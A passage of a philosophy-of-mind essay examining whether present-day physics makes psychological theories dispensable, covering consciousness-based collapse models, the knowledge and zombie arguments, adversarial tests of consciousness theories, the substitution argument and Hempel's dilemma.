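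Nancy Cartwright questions how far any law of physics applies. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she argues that physicists have established their laws only in what she calls "nomological machines", arrangements that shield the objects of study from outside influences. She borrows Otto Neurath's example of a thousand-dollar bill that the wind sweeps across a square in Vienna. No physicist can predict where it will land. Most would say that the laws fix its path but the calculation is too hard. Cartwright replies that they believe this even though nobody has tested the laws in such situations.

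Physical laws have been tested more in brains than on banknotes. In a magnetic resonance scanner, hydrogen nuclei inside a living head respond at about 42.6 megahertz per tesla of magnetic field, the same as in a glass of water to within a few parts in a million. Cartwright might point out that the scanner stands in a shielded room, but the room does not shield the nuclei from the thinking brain around them. However, this tests only one feature of one kind of particle, and Cartwright can accept the result without agreeing that the known laws govern everything the brain does.

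### Does physics have any description of a whole person?

Physics can make psychology dispensable only if some physical descriptions fit rooms with people in them, since otherwise physics has no content for any such room. No physicist has written a complete description of a person. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10^27 atoms, and in quantum mechanics, even a system of *n* particles that can each be in only two states generally takes 2^*n* numbers to describe. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10^90 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If only written descriptions count, physics has no detailed description that fits a person and never will.

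Gyenis clearly means to count solutions that nobody has written down. One of Gyenis's own examples is the Newtonian description of the planets as 10^55 elastic balls, and nobody has solved the equations for that many balls. If only written solutions counted, Newtonian physics would have no content about a newly discovered comet until an astronomer calculated its orbit. Psychology would likewise have no content about most people's pains, because nobody has written about them.

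Gyenis also suggests an alternative test, under which a theory includes whatever a competent user would readily recognize as one of its descriptions. This test works less well here, because a physicist who saw a list of 10^28 positions and velocities would recognize what kind of thing it was but could not check whether it satisfied the equations.

Once we count solutions that nobody has written down, whether one of them fits a person depends on whether the known laws hold inside people. If Broad's forces act in the brain, none of the detailed solutions will fit. The evidence from physiology and from Carroll's argument therefore matters to whether theories of the mind can be dropped now, because it is evidence that suitable descriptions exist.

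In acoustics, one can treat a person speaking as a vibrating source and calculate how the sound spreads without asking what causes the vibration. Since Gyenis allows descriptions to leave things out, a rough acoustic description can fit a consulting room without representing the patient's brain. It distinguishes a room in which she says "yes" from one in which she says "no", even if a soul moved her vocal cords. Cartwright could agree, since she thinks the laws hold in devices like microphones and clocks. Acoustic descriptions don't help with the two silent patients, whose rooms may sound exactly the same. To distinguish them, physics needs a description of what is going on in their heads.

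### Does quantum mechanics need the mind?

A detailed description of a person would have to use quantum mechanics, and some philosophers and physicists have thought that quantum mechanics already refers to minds. The theory describes a system by a wave function, which can combine several states in a "superposition". Suppose an electron is in a superposition of two places, left and right. A detector reacts to it, and a woman reads the result aloud. If the wave function always follows the Schrödinger equation, the superposition spreads to the detector and then to her, and the final state combines her saying "left" with her saying "right". In fact she says only one of them. Textbooks deal with this by adding that a measurement makes the wave function "collapse" into one of the possibilities, with a probability given by the Born rule, but they don't define exactly what counts as a measurement.

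Firt, Hemmo and Shenker wrote in *Hempel's Dilemma* (2022) that "the mental is an indispensable part of the physical theory" in the standard formulation of quantum mechanics, which John von Neumann published in 1932. If they are right, physicists could not replace theories of the mind without relying on one themselves.

Gyenis replies first that no standard textbook presents the theory this way, and that von Neumann's book never uses the words "mind", "mental" or "consciousness". The absence of these words proves little, because von Neumann did describe subjective perception as "related" to measurement, as Chalmers and McQueen (2021) note in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*. But they also find that he left open whether measuring devices or conscious observers trigger the collapse, and that he called the boundary between observer and observed largely arbitrary, so his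 remarks on perception don't make the mind indispensable to his theory. The physicist Eugene Wigner went further in 1961, suggesting in an essay for an anthology of "partly-baked ideas" that consciousness causes collapse. He added that he would not be greatly surprised if the essay turned out to be wrong or unprovable.

Gyenis's main reply is that another theory, Bohmian mechanics, makes the same predictions without mentioning minds. David Bohm published it in 1952, developing an idea of Louis de Broglie's. In this theory, particles always have definite positions and are guided by a wave function that never collapses. When the electron meets the detector, the wave function splits into a "left" part and a "right" part, but the detector's particles end up in only one of them. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory (2025)* explains that one can then ignore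 the other part and calculate as if the wave function had collapsed. The woman says "left" because the detector's particles ended up in the "left" part.

Two theories with the same predictions separate the same regions. So if psychology supervenes on a version of quantum mechanics that mentions minds, it also supervenes on Bohmian mechanics, which makes the same predictions without mentioning them. Only a minority of physicists favour Bohm's theory, but this doesn't affect the argument, which uses the theory only to show that the mental terms add no empirical content. There is still some dispute about how to extend the theory to particles moving close to the speed of light, but this makes little difference when describing patients and consulting rooms.

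### A model in which consciousness causes collapse

The reply fails if consciousness changes what quantum mechanics predicts. Chalmers and McQueen developed Wigner's suggestion into a model of this kind. They don't endorse it, and both have more sympathy for other interpretations, but they think people have dismissed it for poor reasons. Physicists often reject it because it seems to require a non-physical mind, and philosophers often reject non-physical minds because physics seems to leave them nothing to do. Neither objection counts against someone who accepts both ideas, since a non-physical mind might affect the physical world through collapse. The model also doesn't require a non-physical mind. *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (Okon and Sebastián 2018) presents a related theory as fully consistent with materialism.

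The simplest version says that a conscious state can never enter a superposition, and collapses the moment it is about to. This version is certainly false, because of the quantum Zeno effect. In quantum mechanics a system cannot pass from one definite state to another without going through superpositions of the two. Suppose a brain state would turn completely into a different one in a second if nothing interfered, and that *n* evenly spaced collapses interrupt it. In a simple case, the chance that it falls back into the original state every time is

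[cos²(90°/*n*)]^*n*

The probability that the state stays unchanged is 25 per cent with two collapses, 78 per cent with ten and almost 98 per cent with a hundred. With continuous collapse the state never changes, so a sleeper could never wake up.

Chalmers and McQueen therefore let conscious states enter superpositions but make these unstable. They use Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory to identify which systems are conscious. The theory assigns each system a number, Φ, for how much consciousness it has, and a mathematical structure, which they call a Q-shape, for what the experience is like. They need both because, as *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness* reports, a collapse that depended on Φ alone would never break up a superposition of two different experiences with the same amount of consciousness. Seeing blue and seeing green might be an example.

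The collapse works like a game between two gamblers who start with $60 and $40 and bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin until one has everything. The first wins 60 per cent of the time. In the same way, the weights of two experiences in a superposition fluctuate until one of them has all the weight, and each wins with the probability that the Born rule gives it. The more the two Q-shapes differ, the faster the game runs. In the simplest form of such a model, the capacity of two states *i* and *k* to interfere with each other shrinks as

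ρᵢₖ(t) = ρᵢₖ(0) · exp[−(ω/2)(aᵢ − aₖ)² t]

Here *a* is a number that the model assigns to each state, and ω sets the overall speed.

### How could anyone test it?

Collapse destroys interference, which physicists can test for. *Experimental Approaches to Distinguishing Quantum Collapse from Unitary Evolution (2025)* describes a test with two qubits, each of which reads 0 or 1. Both start at 0. The experimenter puts the first into an equal superposition, and an automatic device without consciousness reads it and sets the second to match. A further operation turns |00⟩ into (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 and |11⟩ into (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2.

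If the device did not cause a collapse, the pair was in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 before this operation. The operation produces two |11⟩ terms that cancel, leaving |00⟩, so measuring the second qubit always gives 0. If the device did cause a collapse, the pair was in either |00⟩ or |11⟩, and measuring the second qubit gives 1 half the time. The device must leave no other trace of what it read, because a stray record would destroy the interference even without a collapse.

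Testing the idea that consciousness causes collapse would require replacing the device with something conscious. Bohmian mechanics predicts that the second qubit will still always read 0, while a model with fast enough collapse predicts that it will sometimes read 1. Chalmers and McQueen imagine putting a person into a superposition of experiences and looking for interference, but it may never be possible to isolate a living brain well enough. Simulating a brain on a quantum computer might be easier, though it would test only whether the brain's computations cause collapse.

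Some versions have already failed. In 2019 physicists observed interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms, which counts against any theory on which very simple things are conscious and quickly collapse superpositions of their positions. Integrated information theory attributes a little consciousness to some very simple systems, so a small quantum computer might be enough for a test. In 2016 experimenters built a quantum gate that, in superposition, both swaps two qubits and leaves them alone. But the qubits did not feed back into each other, and the theory usually gives systems without feedback a Φ of zero, so the result did not test the model.

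McQueen, Durham and Müller (2023), in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, designed a system with the missing feedback. Two photons circulate in a pair of crossed optical cables, so that places A and B exchange their states at every step. The paper, which they revised in March 2026, gives a blueprint but reports no experiment. The apparatus is also awkward to interpret, because the result depends on what counts as a basic unit. Under the theory, the system isn't conscious as a whole if the units are the photons, since each carries its own state along, but it is slightly conscious if the units are the places.

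They also found a mathematical obstacle. The pair has four states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. In the version of the theory that Chalmers and McQueen used, states that differ in one digit are similar experiences, and states that differ in both are very different ones. The states are therefore related like the corners of a square, with neighbours closer together than opposite corners. The simplest model gives each state one number, which places the corners on a line. The leftmost corner's two neighbours must both lie the same distance to its right, so they fall on the same point, even though they are opposite corners and should be far apart. Some superpositions must therefore collapse faster or slower than the difference in experience would suggest.

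Adding more numbers for each state solves the problem, but a general model needs 27 numbers for a system of two two-state units and 385 for one of three three-state units. In the latest version of integrated information theory, all four states of the two-unit system count as the same experience, so putting them in superposition would test nothing. A test would need more complex systems, for which McQueen and colleagues expect the predictions to be very hard to compute. Without exact predictions, an experimenter who saw interference disappear could hardly tell whether consciousness or ordinary disturbance from the surroundings had caused it.

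Few physicists expect a positive result. *The Quantum Measurement Problem (2025)*, a review of the field, calls the idea that consciousness causes collapse "historically relevant but discredited". It repeats John Bell's joke about whether the wave function of the world had to wait for the first single-celled creature, or for someone with a PhD, before it could collapse. The joke makes the idea look odd but does not refute it, and the slower and more complex versions remain untested.

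If such a test succeeded, Bohmian mechanics would be false, and Gyenis's reply to Firt, Hemmo and Shenker would no longer work, because it covers only interpretations that make all the same predictions as Bohmian mechanics. But the result would not make psychology indispensable. The reading of a qubit is a physical event, whatever caused it. In this model each conscious state also has its own physical correlate, so two silent patients in different conscious states would still differ physically. Chalmers and McQueen concede that no experiment could show whether consciousness or its physical correlate triggers the collapse, so physicists could write the new law in terms of the correlate alone.

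They would still have to change physics to do so, and a more radical variant would require a larger change. Chalmers and McQueen mention, without much enthusiasm, that experiences of choosing might bias wave-function collapse towards more intelligent actions than the Born rule predicts. People would then behave differently than present-day physics implies. Its detailed descriptions of them would be wrong, as Newtonian descriptions of Mercury's orbit are, but acoustics would still distinguish the different things they said.

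## Could conscious experience be a difference that physics misses?

Anything a psychologist can measure leaves a physical trace, but an experience might not. Many philosophers think a complete physical description of the woman who touches the hot pan would still leave out how the burn feels to her. If they are right, two people might be physically identical but feel different things, and physics would miss the difference.

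### Mary and the zombies

The philosopher Frank Jackson gave this thought its best-known form in 1982. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains, Jackson imagines a scientist called Mary, who lives at a time when people have discovered all the physical facts. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning these facts from lectures on a black-and-white television. She knows everything that happens in the eyes and brain of someone who looks at a ripe tomato, but she has never seen a colour. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. The argument runs roughly as follows:

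1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about seeing red.
2. When she leaves, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. So she did not know every fact about seeing red, although she knew all the physical ones.
4. So some facts are not physical, and physicalism is false.

Some physicalists reply that Mary gains only an ability, such as imagining red or recognizing it by sight. Others think she learns a new way to think about a fact she already knew, like someone who knows that Venus is a planet and then finds out that the morning star is one. Jackson eventually gave up the argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he still takes seriously the possibility that we learn little from science about the intrinsic nature of the world, but he no longer sees this as a reason to think that Mary learns something new about how things are.

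Mary is not a counterexample to present dispensability. When she sees red, light of a new wavelength reaches her eyes and her brain responds, so her first minute outside differs physically from her last minute in the room. The argument threatens dispensability only indirectly. If the physical facts don't imply what red is like, they don't seem to rule out someone who is physically identical to Mary but sees red differently or experiences nothing at all.

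Philosophers call a being of the second kind a zombie. A zombie who touched a hot pan would wince and say "that hurts", but would feel nothing. David Chalmers, who made zombies famous in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), argues that because we can conceive of them without contradiction, they are possible, and physicalism is therefore false. Many physicalists reject the step from "conceivable" to "possible". People could once conceive of water without hydrogen, but if water is H₂O, such water is impossible.

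A philosopher can accept the zombie argument without believing that zombies actually exist. Chalmers (2004), in *How Can We Construct a Science of Consciousness?*, finds it plausible that the right sort of brain process always comes with the associated experience. On this view, zombies would exist only if the laws connecting brains with experiences were different. Gyenis's definition compares only regions of the actual world, so Chalmers can believe that zombies are possible and still accept that physics makes psychology dispensable.

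### Two rooms and a beep

A real counterexample would need two actual situations that differ in experience but not physically. Gyenis adapts Mary's story to ask whether there could be one. Two women, here called Ada and Beth, sit in separate isolated rooms for ten minutes. Both know everything present-day physics implies about red, but neither has ever seen it.

- **Up to minute two**, the rooms are alike according to both physics and psychology. The particles and fields in the women's brains have the same distribution, as far as any accepted measurement could show, and the women would give the same answer to any question.
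- **At minute two**, a loudspeaker asks each woman a question. A psychologist can use it to check what she knows about physics, or whether she has ever seen red.
- **At minute five**, both women hear a loud beep.
- **At minute eight**, the loudspeaker asks whether their knowledge of red has changed since the beep.

If the rooms remain physically alike to the end, could Ada experience red between the beep and the last question while Beth does not?

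If conscious experience is a difference that physics misses, Ada cannot report it in any way that sets her apart from Beth. If their answers differed, the sounds in their rooms would differ too, and the rooms would no longer be physically alike. A quicker pulse or a longer pause before answering would also be a physical difference. If someone had opened Ada's door at the beep and shown her a red object, her answer would differ from Beth's, but the light in her room would also be different.

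So both women must give the same answer. If they both say "no", Ada has just seen red for the first time and denies it. If they both say "yes", Beth reports a change that never happened. Ada cannot correct the record later either, because if the women leave their rooms in the same physical state and physics is complete, they have the same chance of saying any given thing in the same circumstances.

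No measurement that psychologists accept would distinguish Ada's room from Beth's. The claim that only Ada experienced red therefore adds nothing to the empirical content of psychology, even if it is true.

### Empirical and metaphysical dualism

Gyenis distinguishes two claims called dualism. Empirical dualism is the claim that present-day mental theories capture some difference that physics does not. Metaphysical dualism is the claim that some mental entity exists in one region but not in another, although both contain exactly the same physical entities.

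Either claim could be true without the other. If Ada alone experienced red, metaphysical dualism would be true, but empirical dualism could still be false because psychologists would have no way to tell the rooms apart. Empirical dualism would be true if psychologists relied on a telepath who could detect pain where no instrument found a difference. But the telepath might be responding to an undiscovered physical field, in which case the patients would differ physically.

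Gyenis presents metaphysical dualism, defined this way, as only a sufficient condition for being a dualist, and Chalmers's position shows why it is not necessary. If laws of nature give physically identical brains identical experiences, then no two actual regions differ only mentally. Experiences could still be something in addition to the brain, just as a law might make a bell ring whenever a light flashes without making the ringing part of the light. An argument against metaphysical dualism in Gyenis's sense therefore does not rule out this kind of dualism.

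### Occam's Contrastive Razor

Gyenis accepts that metaphysical dualism and the dispensability of psychology could both be true, but argues that nobody should have much confidence in the combination. The argument uses a principle that Gyenis calls Occam's Contrastive Razor. It tells us to give low confidence, for now, to the claim that something exists in one region but not in another if either of these conditions holds:

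- no current empirical theory asserts that the thing exists; or
- every current empirical theory that places the thing in only one of the regions assigns both regions the same empirical content.

The claim about Ada and Beth meets the second condition. A psychologist might assert that only Ada experienced red, but psychology would still assign the same content to both rooms, so the claim is no better supported than the claim that an undetectable ghost sat in Ada's room but not in Beth's.

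The razor applies to differences between the two women, so it gives no reason to think that neither experienced anything. If Ada is conscious, the razor favours the view that Beth is too. Likewise, anyone who knows they are conscious should doubt that an exact physical duplicate of them would be a zombie. Chalmers could agree, since he expects experiences to accompany brain processes.

A dualist might still object that the razor begs the question. Suppose Ada experienced red. She would then have evidence of this that no instrument can record, but the razor counts only what present-day empirical theories can register. If someone used the razor to tell Ada that she experienced nothing, the dualist would be right to object.

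But Ada's experience is evidence about only one of the rooms. To know that she differs from Beth, she would also need to know what Beth experienced, and Beth answers her questions just as Ada would. So even if we count Ada's experience as data, nobody has data on how the two experiences differ. Ada could try sitting through the ten minutes twice and comparing her own experiences. But if she remembers the first session during the second and can tell someone about it, her brain must hold a trace that it did not hold before, so the sessions differ physically.

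Someone can therefore use the razor against a purely mental difference between two physically identical people without begging the question, but using it to argue that experiences do not exist, or that they are nothing more than brain processes, would beg the question.

### Is experience itself a datum?

Chalmers argues that a science of consciousness has to account for two kinds of data. Third-person data are about behaviour and the brain, such as how someone's auditory cortex responds to a piece of music. First-person data are about what it is like to hear the music. Scientists know what it takes to explain third-person data: they look for a mechanism that does the job, as Watson and Crick did for heredity. Chalmers thinks that no explanation of this sort will be enough for experience:

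1. Third-person data are about the structure of physical systems and how they change.
2. Facts about structure and change explain only further facts about structure and change.
3. Explaining those facts does not explain why anyone has experiences.
4. So third-person data cannot wholly explain first-person data.

Critics can dispute the third step, since future neuroscience may explain more than we can now imagine. But even if the argument succeeds, it does not count against dispensability. Chalmers distinguishes explanation from correlation and expects experiences to be systematically correlated with brain processes. If the correlation is exact, every difference in experience comes with a physical difference, whether or not physics explains any of the differences in experience.

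Gyenis mainly discusses theories that describe people from the outside, but suggests in a footnote that the account could also cover experience from the inside. An experience would take the place of a history-description and would fit a situation if it were accurate there. For example, an experience of something red would fit a room containing something red. The thesis would then be that people's experiences can differ in content only if physics can also distinguish the circumstances in which they occur.

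This extension does not seem to cover the disputed cases, because it classifies situations by which experiences would be accurate in them rather than by which experiences people actually have. Neither Ada's room nor Beth's contains anything red, so an experience of red would be inaccurate in both. Similarly, if tomatoes look to one person the way limes look to another, both may still correctly pick out ripe tomatoes.

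In *Who's On First?* (2003), Daniel Dennett denies that science needs a separate class of first-person data. He distinguishes experiences from people's beliefs about them, the judgments that express those beliefs, and the sounds people make when they speak. Scientists record the sounds and interpret them to work out what people believe about their experiences. He argues that they have no reason to go further. An experience you did not believe you had would be as inaccessible to you as to everyone else, and if you believed in an experience you did not have, scientists would need to explain your belief. Dennett calls this method heterophenomenology. He admits that it can be "somewhat creepy", since an investigator using it would respond to your shouts that the building was on fire by writing down that you believed it was.

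Dennett challenged Chalmers to name an experiment that this method does not allow. Chalmers conceded, in a reply that Dennett quotes, that "both views can accommodate experiments equally". Whenever Chalmers treats a report as a guide to someone's experience, Dennett can treat the same report as behaviour. Chalmers maintains that most researchers interpret reports his way, as fallible evidence of something else. Scientists continue the dispute, and *Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'* identifies the most heated question as how far the field must work with purely first-person data, which contain information not available from outside.

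### What did the largest comparison of theories test?

Neuroscientists have proposed many theories about which brain processes go with experience. In a large experiment published in 2025, the Cogitate consortium compared two of the best known. Supporters of integrated information theory, which Chalmers and McQueen used in their collapse model, locate consciousness mainly in the back of the cortex. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory hold that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely in a burst of activity called "ignition". They give a central role to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

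Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, describe how supporters of both theories agreed with neutral researchers in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as a failure. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants watched faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each of which stayed on a screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and looked out for a few rare targets. The researchers scanned 120 of the participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging, recorded the magnetic fields around the heads of 102, and used electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients with epilepsy. They tested three pairs of predictions:

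| | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what someone sees | Best at the back of the cortex; prefrontal activity adds nothing | Prefrontal cortex too | Both regions revealed whether it was a face or an object; only the back clearly revealed which way a face was turned |
| Activity while the picture stays on | Lasts as long as the picture at the back | Prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration; in the planned analysis, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts |
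| Which areas work in synchrony | Areas at the back, for as long as the experience lasts | Prefrontal cortex and areas specialized for faces or objects, briefly | The planned measure supported neither; a further measure found brief prefrontal links but no lasting ones at the back |

Ferrante and colleagues regard the lack of lasting synchrony as the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, though they had only 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas. The missing burst at the end of each picture is harder to attribute to the equipment, because prefrontal electrodes responded strongly when the same pictures appeared, and electrodes elsewhere detected responses when they disappeared. What people saw clearly changed when a picture disappeared, so the workspace should have registered the change. The team declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that we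 can learn more from the experiment about the measurements than about the theories.

The experiment tested claims about where and when activity occurs in the brain. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the theories' mathematical or computational cores are hard to test, and that supporters could keep a theory's core and say it applies to another part of the brain. The experiment assumed that participants consciously experienced the pictures. This was reasonable because the pictures were clear and in the centre of view, and a separate experiment checked the assumption with a surprise memory test. But answers to a memory test are behaviour, which a physicist could also record.

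### The substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the usual way of testing such theories has a deeper flaw. An experimenter uses a theory to predict someone's experience from data about the brain, and separately infers the experience from what the person reports. If *o* is everything the experimenter recorded, the test counts against the theory when

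inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*)

In words, the inferred experience is not among those the theory predicts. For example, a woman might say she sees a cat when the theory predicts from her brain scan that she sees a dog.

Suppose an engineer could replace the woman with a system that gives exactly the same reports but works differently inside, so that the theory predicts a different experience for it. The experimenter would infer the same experience both times, but the two predictions are incompatible, so at least one of them conflicts with that inference. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if one can always vary the internal data while keeping the reports fixed, every possible report comes with some system for which prediction and inference disagree. Then either the theory is already false or no report reveals the right experience. Engineers can already make such replacements for some artificial networks by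 "unfolding" a network with feedback loops into one without loops that gives the same outputs. Integrated information theory attributes no consciousness to the unfolded network.

A theorist could avoid substitutions by defining experience in terms of what a system can report. Prediction and inference would then agree whatever happened, so no experiment could test the theory. Kleiner and Hoel place behaviourist theories in this group, and arguably some versions of workspace theory.

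Ganesh (2020) replies in *No Substitute for Functionalism* that no substitutions exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. This protects those theories from the original argument. But if such a theory avoids the argument only because it predicts the same experience for everything that gives the same reports, it is untestable in the way Kleiner and Hoel describe.

Another reply is to trust only human reports. Kleiner and Hoel object that this would make animal behaviour worthless as evidence. If an octopus acted as though it were in pain and a theory predicted that it felt none, researchers would have to side with the theory. Kleiner and Hoel also think experimenters could probably find substitutions within human brains, for instance by stimulating them magnetically.

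A middle course is to trust reports more when they come from systems that resemble us. Suppose a woman and a computer that looks up its answers in an enormous table both say "I see a face". The experimenter has more reason to believe the woman, because her brain is like the experimenter's own. On this approach, the same words support different inferences, and replacing the woman with the computer does not refute the theory. But it is hard to decide which resemblances matter, since that is largely what theories of consciousness disagree about.

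Kleiner and Hoel hoped for theories in which reports constrain the internal data without fully determining them, but they knew of none. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that there is more room for such theories about humans than about large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because humans are much less like any available non-conscious substitute.

### If physics is closed, can experiments decide?

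Kleiner and Hartmann (2021), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, reach a more sweeping conclusion from a premise very close to Gyenis's. They argue as follows:

1. Experimenters have to store or transmit their results, for example on a hard disk, on paper or as spoken words.
2. Physical events determine what these records contain. Two hard disks cannot hold different data unless some regions on them are magnetized differently.
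3. If a theory of consciousness respects the closure of physics, it accepts every physical event that natural science determines and changes none of them.
4. So any two theories that respect closure allow exactly the same records in every experiment, and no experiment can decide between them.

All results are physical, and Gyenis concludes from this that physics can do without theories of the mind. Kleiner and Hartmann conclude that scientists should give up closure, which they call unscientific because it would make the differences between theories of consciousness untestable. They want theorists to specify how consciousness changes what people report.

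But an assumption can be true even if it leaves some questions unanswerable, so inconvenience for one field is a poor reason to reject closure. Scientists can also investigate closure. The evidence for it comes from physics and physiology, and a successful test of a collapse model would be evidence against it.

Experiments like the Cogitate comparison can also still test theories of consciousness, because the argument applies only to theories that already agree with natural science about every physical event. If a theory predicts a burst of prefrontal activity where none occurs, it doesn't meet that condition, and an experiment can show this. Kleiner and Hartmann accept that experiments may reveal such errors.

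Once theorists have corrected those errors, two theories could match on every neuron and still differ about experience. Suppose that a picture stays on the screen for 1.5 seconds, and that both theories correctly describe a short prefrontal burst and longer activity at the back of the brain. According to one theory, the viewer's experience lasts as long as the activity at the back, while according to the other it ends with the burst. Both predict that she will say she saw the picture the whole time. If people are usually right about such things, her answer favours the theory on which the experience lasted. Researchers can therefore still choose between the theories, but only by relying on an assumption that the experiment does not test.

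Kleiner and Hartmann deny that theories of temperature face the same problem, and Kleiner and Hoel point out that physicists can measure molecules and temperature independently. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because the motions of molecules also determine what a thermometer shows. Someone could propose that the temperature of a gas is really some other property of its molecules, without changing any prediction about where the molecules go. Physicists would reject the proposal because they assume that thermometers track temperature, and thermometer readings do not follow that other property. Researchers similarly assume that reports track experience. But hardly anyone thinks a gas might have a hidden temperature that affects nothing, not even a thermometer, whereas many people think an experience could be hidden in this way.

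The assumption about reports is less useful for animals. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to compare the same two theories in monkeys and mice (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). Electrodes can show whether the predicted activity occurs in a mouse's brain, but the mouse cannot report whether it saw anything.

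## Will mental theories stay dispensable as physics changes?

Gyenis's argument from measurement is about today's physics, which physicists expect to change. They have no accepted theory of quantum gravity, which would have to describe both very small and very massive things. Firt and colleagues point out that in various approaches to such a theory, even space and time are not fundamental. If physicists ever could no longer distinguish two people whom psychologists can, psychology would stop being dispensable. Physicalists have faced a related worry, known as "Hempel's dilemma", for decades.

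### Hempel's dilemma

Physicalists who define "physical" as "described by physics" have to say which physics they mean. If they mean today's physics, physicalism is probably false, because physicists are unlikely to have discovered every basic property. Any they have missed would be neither physical by this definition nor dependent on anything physical, even if those properties had nothing to do with minds. If physicalists mean the finished physics of the future, nobody can say what physicalism claims, because nobody knows what that physics will contain. It might even include minds among its basic ingredients, and physicalism would then be true of a world that most physicalists would call dualist.

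In a 1980 commentary on Goodman's *Ways of Worldmaking*, Hempel objected to a thesis about language that philosophers often attribute to Neurath and Carnap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it as the claim that every statement means the same as some physical statement. Hempel asked which physics would supply the language. Eighteenth-century physicists spoke of "caloric fluid", a substance that supposedly made things hot, and today's vocabulary will change too. He did not discuss future physics in that passage. Daniel Stoljar remarks in *Hempel's Dilemma* (2009) that few if any physicalists still make claims about synonymy, so Hempel's point might seem out of date.

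Tim Crane and Hugh Mellor stated the problem more generally in 1990. They considered the proposal that a science is physical if it reduces in principle to physics. If that means present physics, any later extension of physics will not count as physical. If it means future physics, the proposal cannot tell us which sciences are physical, as it was meant to, until we already know which ones future physics has to cover.

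Melnyk (1997), in *How to keep the 'physical' in physicalism*, named the dilemma and stated it as a problem about physical properties. Melnyk defines physicalism by today's physics and admits that it may then be improbable, but argues that one can still accept it if it is more probable than each of its relevant rivals, which don't include theories that nobody has formulated yet. Similarly, a doctor might treat a patient for the most likely of several diseases even if she thinks its probability is only 30 per cent. This may justify being a physicalist today, but it gives no reason to think that physicalism will survive the next change in physics.

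J.J.C. Smart was more confident. He argued in 1978 that no revolution in physics will teach us anything important about the mind, because the brain is a network of neurons and neurons consist of ordinary matter. Firt and colleagues distrust such forecasts. They recall that the physicist Albert Michelson wrote in 1903 that physicists had already discovered all the more important fundamental laws, and that Stephen Hawking suggested in 1980 that physicists might have a complete theory by the end of the century. Both later changed their minds. But Smart's forecast is narrower than Michelson's and Hawking's, and Carroll's argument from collider experiments supports it, because a discovery at very high energies need not change the chemistry of a neuron.

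Stoljar rejects defining "physical" by either today's physics or the finished one. Medieval physicists believed that a thrown stone carries an "impetus", which keeps it moving and gradually fades. Impetus is surely a physical property, but nothing has it, so it appears in neither today's physics nor a true and complete physics. A definition based on any one theory will leave out properties that other physical theories posit. Stoljar concludes that "physical" has to be defined by a kind of theory, and admits that it is extremely hard to say which kind. Anyone making claims about future physics faces much the same difficulty.

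### From today's physics to tomorrow's

Gyenis responds by changing the claim to one about present dispensability. This claim is not about what exists, so it can be true even if physicists have missed some basic properties. Nineteenth-century astronomers did not know what makes stars shine, but they could tell a bright star from a dim one. Similarly, physicists with an incomplete theory may still be able to detect every difference that psychologists detect.

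That leaves the future. Gyenis argues as follows:

1. Today's physics separates every pair of regions that today's mental theories separate.
2. Future physics will separate every pair of regions that today's physics separates.
3. If one theory separates every pair that a second separates, and the second separates every pair that a third separates, then the first separates every pair that the third separates.
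4. So future physics will separate every pair of regions that today's mental theories separate.

If A ≲ B means that B separates every pair of regions that A separates, the argument is short enough to write on one line:

today's mental theories ≲ today's physics ≲ future physics

Future dispensability, the conclusion that mental theories will stay dispensable, doesn't depend on a guess about what future physicists will believe in. Even if physicists in three hundred years no longer think that air consists of molecules, they can distinguish the two women with the hot pans as long as they can still tell the sound of "that hurts" from the sound of "that's fine".

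The third step is a matter of logic, and the argument from measurement provides the evidence for the first. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on the second step, which Gyenis calls "future empirical structure realism". It is logically possible that a future theory will fail to preserve some distinction of today's physics, but Gyenis thinks the history of physics makes this very unlikely.

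### Two inductions from the same history

In the 1780s Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace measured the heat that a body gave off by weighing the water from the ice it melted. Physicists who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric took the weight of the water as a sign of how much caloric had left the body. Later physicists gave up caloric and spoke of energy instead, but they can still distinguish a body that melts a kilogram of ice from one that melts half a kilogram.

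According to Gyenis, later physicists have always kept every empirical distinction that earlier physicists could draw, so they will probably continue to do so. Gyenis calls this an "optimistic meta-induction", in contrast with the pessimistic induction. In *Two construals of Hempel's dilemma*, Buzaglo (2024) traces the pessimistic induction to the philosopher Larry Laudan and summarizes it as the argument that all past empirical theories turned out to be false, so today's probably are too. A standard example is the caloric theory of heat, which was successful even though caloric does not exist.

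The pessimistic and optimistic inductions can both be sound, because the first is about the entities that physicists have abandoned and the second is about the distinctions they have kept. When physicists replaced caloric with energy, for example, they abandoned an entity but kept a distinction. Physicists in the year 2300 might all reject electrons and still be able to distinguish any two rooms that physicists can distinguish today.

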